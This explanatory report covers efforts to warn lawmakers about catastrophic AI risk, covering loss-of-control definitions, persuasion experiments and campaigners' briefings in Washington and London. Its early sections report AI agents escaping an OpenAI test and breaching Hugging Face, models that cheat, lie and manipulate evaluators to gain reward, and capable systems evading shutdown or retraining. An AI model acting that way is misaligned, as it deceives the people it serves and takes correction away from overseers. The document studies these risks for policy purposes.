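# Warning decision-makers about catastrophic AI risk, and whether the AI community can share one simple message

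## The warning, the people who give it and the people who can act on it

Researchers, company executives and campaigners warn governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill very large numbers of people or do lasting damage to society. They give these warnings in open letters, testimony to legislatures, private briefings and public lectures. In November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the "godfather" of AI, said that a colleague thought AI systems could take control from humans within 18 months, and that he found this terrifying. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he planned to tell a group of government leaders the same thing that Friday and see how they reacted. Many people who give such warnings hope to reach more people by having experts give the message together,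 in the same few words. The best-known attempt is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on extinction that Hinton and several company chiefs signed in 2023.

### What the words mean

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of society. Extinction risk, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, is its extreme case. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but would leave billions of people alive, so someone can believe that AI poses a catastrophic risk and still doubt that it could cause extinction.

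Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. But on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). An American official who speaks of super intelligence may therefore mean any kind of AI.

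Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Some expert definitions are stricter than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a still broader definition, which includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

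Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared many such definitions and feared that officials without a common one would raise false alarms over small failures and miss the early signs of large ones. They proposed three degrees: a deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; a bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain; and a strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that permanent loss of control could also leave humans alive on the margins of a world they no longer direct.

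These differences in how people define loss of control affect how they describe a single event. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped a test at the AI company OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited it as a significant loss of control, the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’*. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, judged that one intrusion was far from humans permanently losing control of AI. Both descriptions are defensible because OpenAI stopped the agents, and only some definitions require that nobody can stop them.

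### Two routes to catastrophe

In the first route, people misuse AI. Someone who wants to do harm but lacks the skill, staff or time uses an AI system to make up the shortfall. The attack gets past defences that would have stopped a weaker attacker, and the damage spreads. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, describes how this works in cyberattacks. AI tools speed up the work from reconnaissance to writing code that exploits a weakness, so a small group can attack more targets with less expertise. Even a limited breach can spread through connected systems into critical infrastructure.

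Biological weapons raise the same concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess how much the need to obtain materials still holds novices back.

In the second route, nobody intends the harm. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The model produces answers or actions, a scoring method grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score only approximates what the developers want, and where the two differ, training strengthens whatever scores well. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no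 better at answering correctly. Even when the score matches what the developers want, a model can learn the wrong thing. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Greater ability does not fix this fault and may make it worse. The colleague who alarmed Hinton is Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who co-invented a standard method of training chatbots. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Almost any goal becomes harder to reach if a system is shut down or retrained, so a capable system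 with the wrong goal would also tend to evade correction. If it also has access to networks, money or computers, people may be unable to stop it.

Bengio and colleagues say this second route requires a system that is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has been deployed where it has the opportunity. In February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the ability. By September, Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said of the Hugging Face breach that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel still did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider that uncertainty reassuring.

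The routes can overlap, because a person could instruct a system to escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems as one way to lose control. It also lists a path in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, with no single moment of failure.

The likelihood of any of this remains a matter of personal judgement. In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, and in December 2024 Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20% over thirty years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The two figures concern different events over different periods, so averaging them would not produce a meaningful expert estimate. Bengio and colleagues record that other specialists think such outcomes implausible,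 because they expect either that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Who gives the warning

The AI community consists of people who build AI, study it or campaign about it. It contains several groups, and a person can belong to more than one.

- AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and mainly worry about loss of control.
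- Specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity mainly worry about misuse, by criminals, terrorists or hostile states.
- Leaders and staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often share these fears but also worry that a rival will overtake them if they slow down alone.
- AI ethics scholars mainly worry about harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and some of them regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction.
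- Scholars who regard AI as a "normal technology" expect it to change society over decades, through firms and bureaucracies, and worry about policy that treats it as a separate species.
- Campaigners for a pause, a temporary halt to training more capable models, mainly worry that development is outrunning the law; one such group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026, as an Associated Press report on WPXI described.
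- Trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association mainly worry about conflicting state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Members of these groups can look at the same fact and recommend opposite policies. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of AI-assisted cyberattacks. People who think AI is mostly hype would call the danger overrated. People who see AI as a normal technology might expect defensive tools to spread and contain the danger over the next couple of decades. People who expect superintelligence might foresee autonomous attacks that humans can't control, and want a revolution in regulation.

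### Who can act on it

Legislators can make a rule binding on every company. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026, gives an idea of how far a law could go. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). State legislatures have already passed laws. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, counts loss of control among the incidents that frontier developers should report, as Stix and colleagues note.

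Heads of government can move faster, but with weaker tools. They direct departments, negotiate with other countries and pressure companies. An American president cannot impose new duties on private firms without legal authority, which helps explain why so much recent federal policy consists of requests. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a June order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release.

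Regulators apply existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of several AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Regulators have little expertise, however. The federal centre that tests AI models has no permanent head and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

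The head of an AI company can stop a training run or withhold a model without a vote. After the July breach, OpenAI isolated the models involved and paused some training, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Such a decision binds only that company, and its head can reverse it.

Of these people, legislators probably depend most on others to explain the subject. An office with two to five policy staff has to cover health, taxes, defence and everything else that comes to a vote, and few such offices can spare anyone to read technical evaluations of AI models. They also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a government without its own expertise reacts late and relies on outsiders. When an AI system fails, members of a new House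 caucus on AI safety plan to draw on their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But a legislator whose outside experts contradict one another has little basis for choosing between them.

### The argument for a shared message

A shared message, a short text that people with different views endorse in the same words, is meant to solve that problem. The argument for it has four premises:

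1. Decision-makers will not act on a risk that they do not take seriously.
2. They take a risk seriously when experts speak about it with one voice.
3. AI experts can agree on a short message without misstating what they believe.
4. Such a message leads to useful action.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only about a 41% chance.

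A decision-maker could quite possibly reduce the risk without believing in it, which would count against the first premise. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read Trump's June order as a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and testing for those risks could also reveal more dangerous abilities. The premise is more likely to hold for measures that make little sense except as protection against catastrophe, such as a ban on superintelligence.

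The second premise would be weakened if leaders ignored experts who agreed, or acted for some other reason while experts still disagreed. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that the breach prompted them. But Lieu had taken the risk seriously long before then, having signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, so his case doesn't show whether the breach or agreement among experts moved him. Pressure from voters is another possible explanation. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of respondents said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections.

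Disagreement among experts does not by itself refute the third premise. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both sincerely call it a priority. The premise would be weaker if signatories rejected what readers reasonably take the text to mean, or if the only wording everyone could honestly accept were too vague for a legislator to learn anything from it. The first problem could easily arise, as the competing definitions of loss of control show.

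The fourth premise fails if a message leads to no measure, or to one that does not lower the chance of catastrophe enough to be worth adopting. Some evidence supports this pessimism. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts, over three rounds, to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts doubted most of them, rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They preferred voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. But they answered in January and February 2025, well before the events of summer and autumn 2026, so their forecast about Congress in particular may be out of date.

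### Where things stood in December 2026

By December 2026, company chiefs, scientists, senators and campaigners were all publicly warning about catastrophic AI risk, and 64% of Americans in a September poll reported by WPXI thought AI had developed too fast. The United States still had no binding federal law on catastrophic AI risk. In August, American lawyers told Slaughter and May, for *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), that no single comprehensive federal law governed AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI on 4 December. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but Congress had passed none of them, and most provisions of the strongest bill would take effect only 18 months after passage. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, six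 companies had promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by 31 December, under an accord with no formal means of enforcement.

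## What persuasion means and what experiments have measured

The argument for a shared message assumes that decision-makers take a risk seriously when experts agree about it. But "taking it seriously" can mean several things, and people who claim to have persuaded a politician often don't say which of them they achieved. There are at least five possible results:

- Hearing: the warning reaches the decision-maker, who pays attention to it.
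- Believing: the decision-maker thinks the danger is real, or more likely than they used to think.
- Ranking: the decision-maker puts the danger above other problems that need the same time, money or votes.
- Taking a public stance: the decision-maker goes on the record with a signature, speech or vote.
- Acting: the decision-maker uses the powers of their office to change what companies or officials do, for example through a law, an order or a halt to a training run.

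A person can stop at any of these stages. Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters when interpreting experiments. In an experiment, everyone receives the message because researchers pay people to read or watch it. A political campaign has to compete for attention first. Including the cost of doing so, Chen and colleagues estimated that traditional campaigning costs about $100 for each voter it persuades.

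Changes in belief can also fade. In one of their experiments, 5,198 people watched a video, talked to a chatbot or saw something unrelated. The video, in which a teacher argued for an immigration policy, raised support for the policy by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, the effect had fallen to 0.20 points.

People who believe a warning may still give the risk low priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But in June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign group where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The NBC exit poll of November 2026 suggests those rankings may be out of date in the United States, although voters who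 worry about AI and data centres may not be thinking of a catastrophe.

A public stance doesn't guarantee action either. Lieu's signature and bill had not led to a law by December 2026. Action can also come without belief, as Trump's June order on testing frontier models may show. So evidence that a warning achieved one of these results is weak evidence that it achieved another.

### A Harvard audience before and after a warning

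On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the threat of extinction from superintelligence. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that chatbots might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

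Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave attendees the same anonymous survey before and after the event; 129 people completed the first, 113 the second, and 89 both. In the main question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, assuming that AI companies proceed largely without outside interference. A person who expects governments to intervene could therefore give a high answer and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

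The mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only move by a whole range at a time (here from 40–60% to 60–80%). Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

Who moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the subject:

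| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing about it before.)

Only two of the ten self-described experts moved, both down, so the table gives little reason to think that experts become less worried when they hear the case. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but the experts may also have heard nothing new. Attendees also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed their sense of how much they had known.

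Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole group. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but they did not survey the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted. The effect of the immigration video shrank by more than 40% in five weeks.

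Another question used the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96% of the 89 respondents, a net gain of two people. Only six people had not agreed beforehand, so agreement had little room to rise (a ceiling effect). The share who agreed strongly had more room, and it rose from 73% to 85%, or by eleven people. Respondents could call AI a priority without giving up anything else, so the question doesn't measure how they would rank it against competing priorities, which is the ranking that matters to a legislator.

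The starting point was high because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. In 2023, 70% of American voters polled agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. An audience that starts at 50% may respond to a talk differently from a committee of legislators, most of whom had not chosen to hear about extinction.

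The study also had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the argument and how much from other causes, such as seeing the question twice. The organisers could have measured the effect of seeing the question twice by randomly sending half of the audience to an unrelated lecture and surveying everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after listening to a speaker who argued for them, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also had an interest in the result because he co-wrote both the book and the study.

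### Randomised tests of warnings

Experiments with random assignment avoid the control-group problem, but their setting is more artificial. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest on AI catastrophe, three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none.

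In two experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Reading a few headlines can therefore change beliefs slightly.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested a common complaint among AI ethics scholars that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. They found no consistent sign of this. Participants who had read about extinction still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. This supports the case for a shared message, because it suggests that some of the AI community can warn about extinction without making the public care less about the harms others study. It doesn't show whether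 legislators, who have limited time on the agenda, would also pay attention to both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people supported or signed a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to taking a public stance, but they focus on the ratings in their article.

A longer text had stronger effects on some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI systems safe. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change, was 147,324 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. These factors measure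 the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is odd because that fear is central to many warnings about catastrophe. One possible explanation is that the packet made people gloomier about AI in general without teaching them the specific danger. Another is noise, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading. They also changed the questions about safety testing, so part of the drop in confidence there may come from the change in questions. They compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers, the same limitation as at Harvard.

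If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could weaken support for having governments test models before release, which many campaigners want. A reader who concludes from the warning that tests don't work might instead prefer a pause, or decide that nothing can be done.

Hou and colleagues used the rest of their study to test whether the style of a text matters. They randomly gave another 718 people neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which described the systems in human terms, as things that "think" or "decide". The wording had little or no immediate effect on opinions. The researchers suggest that readers may respond more to a text's claims about AI than to whether it makes AI sound human. This comparison covers only one feature of style, but campaigners also vary length, tone and who delivers the message.

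### The message people choose and the message that moves them

Many campaigners believe that extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are closer to the misuse route to catastrophe, had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

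Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why extinction came last: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. These are plausible, but the test can't distinguish between them. The method also only compares messages with one another, so a message that comes last may still have an effect. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential headlines did raise concern about catastrophe. Together, the results could mean that a warning about extinction changes some beliefs, while a warning about jobs is the one people say would get them to write to Congress. But in focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs yet rarely connected the danger to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

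A more basic problem with asking people which message is compelling is that their judgements rarely match the message's measured effect on attitudes, as Chen and colleagues point out. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, compared the guesses of people who work in politics with those of members of the public. According to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, they gathered 172 written political messages, and the practitioners were no better than the public at identifying the more persuasive ones, with both groups doing barely better than chance.

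This should make campaigners on all sides more modest. A political veteran who is certain that the word "extinction" puts people off may be wrong, and so may a researcher who is certain that only bluntness works. Small experiments cost little compared with a national campaign and give better evidence than either person's intuition.

If extinction feels too remote, one remedy would be to make it feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some future event. They tested it in two experiments, neither of them about AI risk. One, with 1,007 participants, used a scenario in which cuts to science funding left the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment. The other, with 894 participants, used a cyberattack on satellites. They randomly assigned people to write such a story,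 read an expert-written story on the same subject or write about something unrelated.

Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and effects of this size are moderate.) Support for policy rose less evenly, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, where the gain over unrelated writing was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. But they also changed the questions between the two experiments, so the subject may not fully explain the difference.

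A vivid story about AI could therefore make a catastrophe feel personal and still win little support for a law. The stories also had more effect on people who knew less about the subject, especially in the science-funding experiment. This matches the pattern among newcomers at Harvard and makes that pattern more believable, because the experiment was randomised.

### Telling people that experts agree

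None of these tests examined the second premise's central claim, that agreement among experts is what persuades people. Research on other scientific subjects comes closer, and it often relies on the Gateway Belief Model. In this model, people learn that most scientists agree, correct their estimate of how many agree, become more inclined to hold the belief themselves, and then become more inclined to support a policy. The best-known case is climate change, with the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it.

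In this model, a consensus message affects policy support only indirectly, so its effect can shrink at each step. Suppose a message leads half its audience to revise their estimate of scientific agreement, a fifth of those people then change their own belief, and a fifth of that smaller group change their minds about policy. The message would have changed the policy views of 2% of the audience. These numbers are invented, but they show how a message could correct many people's misperception of scientific agreement and still do very little to help pass a law.

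Wording also matters. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, which tested messages about medicinal cannabis, adds to evidence that people respond more to a statement that experts agree than to a statement that substantial evidence exists, which is encouraging for people who collect signatures. But the study warns that a statement of agreement appeals to authority, and that agreement among experts is not necessarily a scientific consensus. It also cites Landrum and Slater's criticism that there may be no accurate count of how many scientists agree. Many people don't know what a scientific consensus is, and the study suggests this may contribute to a belief that the consensus was manufactured.

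Warnings about AI are more vulnerable to these objections than warnings about climate change. The 97% figure concerns a factual question, the cause of warming, whereas an open letter on AI usually records a judgement about priorities. A legislator who sees several hundred signatures also can't tell how many researchers read the letter and declined to sign. A survey can report what share of respondents hold a view, but answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers varied widely. The median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave far higher answers than most. "Experts agree that the risk is not zero" would be an honest summary of such numbers, but a weak message. People also have a ready reason to suspect a manufactured consensus, because company chiefs are among the signatories and critics already argue, as Hoes and Gilardi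 note, that talk of existential risk serves the interests of technology companies.

Appeals to consensus may not be the best use of a short message, at least with the public. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children did better when they described a concrete danger than when they appealed to consensus. Like the rest of the test, this result is limited because it measures only which messages people picked.

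### Emails to state legislators

Unlike ordinary survey respondents, legislators have staff, party leaders and voters to consider, and many groups want their attention. The most relevant experiment on them is in Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly varying what the offices received.

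Some emails told a story, either about growing competition between the United States and China or about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Other emails offered expert information and fact sheets. A control email only described the think tank and linked to its website. The researchers also varied whether the emails emphasised economic and geopolitical competition or ethical and social effects. They then counted clicks on the links, registrations for a webinar on AI and attendance at it.

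Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked just as well as expert information, which they had not expected because governments put so much effort into acquiring technical expertise. They also found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of political party.

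The percentages are relative, so they can make the effect sound larger than it was. If 3 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 responded to a story. A click is also evidence only that someone heard the message, and that person may have been an aide. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their beliefs, sponsored a bill or voted differently. The stories also weren't about extinction. A wrongful arrest is a concrete harm to a named man, which a legislator can easily picture and repeat in a speech. A warning about superintelligence may not work in the same way.

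Legislative offices engaged more in states with better-resourced legislatures, and also in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. The states with the fewest staff probably need outside information most, yet they were less likely to respond. The greater interest in states without AI laws resembles the movement among newcomers at Harvard, although a click is a different result from a change in belief. If unfamiliarity does make people more receptive, the same email would probably achieve less in December 2026 than in 2021, because legislators have since heard a great deal about AI.

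The experiment provides some evidence about experts but almost none about agreement among them. To test the second premise, researchers would need to send some offices a warning from experts who agree and others an equally alarming warning from experts who disagree, then follow the offices long enough to see what they sponsor and how they vote. There is little other research. Pugel, Long and colleagues note in *Profiles of policymaker engagement with scientific communication* that there is limited recent evidence on how legislators engage with email and even less on how they engage with scientific information. The main evidence on what happens when someone explains extinction risk to a lawmaker in person is campaigners' reports of their own meetings.

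## Meetings with lawmakers in Washington and London

Two campaigners have published unusually detailed reports of their meetings with lawmakers and their staff. One spent part of 2023 in Washington, when few people in Congress knew much about AI. The other has worked in the British Parliament since 2024, for a group that later drafted a bill to ban superintelligence. Both had an interest in showing that their work was worthwhile, but they give enough detail for a reader to disagree with them.

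### Washington, May and June 2023

In March 2023, Akash Wasil began working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety, where he was helping to respond to a federal request for comments on AI accountability. He wanted to know what policymakers would think of his ideas, but most of the people he asked in AI governance had never spoken to congressional staff, and the few who had spoken to staff hadn't discussed AI risk. He consulted 10 to 20 people about going to Washington himself. Several encouraged him, most were unsure, and one prominent figure told him not to go. Wasil recounts this under the name Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath.

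Wasil sent a short mass email to staff who worked on technology policy, naming his employer and mentioning the comments he was drafting. This led to about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mostly legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. He doubts that he could have arranged so many meetings on any other subject.

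He usually began by offering to answer questions. Most staff preferred him to start, so he introduced the centre, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some ideas for regulation and paused. Some then asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how the United States could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many needed the basics explained, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build frontier systems.

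Wasil had expected people to laugh at talk of extinction, but they didn't. Most had no firm opinion and found the danger plausible, and a few said they already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Very few planned to do anything about it, though, and a typical response was that they were glad someone else was thinking about the problem. They had around a hundred other priorities, and Wasil thinks he mostly just moved AI risk up their list.

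About one office in ten was considering legislation on AI. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill, which is 6 to 8% of his meetings. He thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

He points out that congressional staff are polite to visitors, so he gave more weight to what they did than to what they said. Some introduced him to colleagues, some sent him drafts their offices were working on, and a few introduced him to members of Congress (two in total). Only a minority of offices did any of these things.

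The meetings are also limited evidence of how staff respond to warnings about loss of control. Wasil included it in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point, so he can't say how they would have reacted to a blunt account of a superintelligence that nobody can stop. He would emphasise it more if he held the meetings again. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction partway through his trip, and he cited it from then on. He didn't compare the meetings before and after its publication, though that would have been useful evidence on whether agreement among experts persuades people.

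The changes he would make are mostly practical. Staff kept asking whether he had draft legislation, and he thinks they would have taken him more seriously if he had. He would also have brought a one-page summary sooner, because the centre's comments ran to more than 20 pages. He left thinking that Congress was unusually open-minded about AI but that getting it to do anything was still very hard, because a bill can fail at many stages and each party then controlled one chamber.

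In a later review of the dialogue, Wasil wrote that there was no longer much point in telling officials in Washington that AI matters for national security, because they already believed it. He worried about how they would act on that belief, because he said the usual American response to a dangerous new technology is to develop it before an adversary does. An official who has learned only that AI is powerful and dangerous could reasonably decide to speed up its development. Wasil therefore wants campaigners to explain misalignment, the danger that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because that danger remains even if the United States builds the system first.

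### London, from September 2024

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, instead asked parliamentarians to put their names to a text. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes more than 150 meetings she held between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians in person and 14 with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

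The campaign statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, with superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

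When ControlAI first showed this text to some staff and MPs, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez admits she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. Their mistake fits the finding by Broockman and colleagues that people who work in politics are poor judges of which messages persuade.

But ControlAI never offered a version without the word "extinction", so we don't know how many more people would have signed a milder text. The wording also made signing easier than the prediction suggests, because the sentence about extinction only reports, accurately, what others have said. A careful politician could sign the text without believing that AI might kill everyone.

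The request was also modest. As an MP points out in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour MPs who signed were therefore asking the government to keep its party's promise, while opposition MPs could sign to embarrass the government for not having kept it.

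### How a briefing works

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says she first looked for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to people she had no connection with. If they didn't answer, she wrote again, assuming they were busy rather than uninterested. Nobody got angry, she says, and some thanked her.

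She estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". Some peers had no staff to research AI for them.

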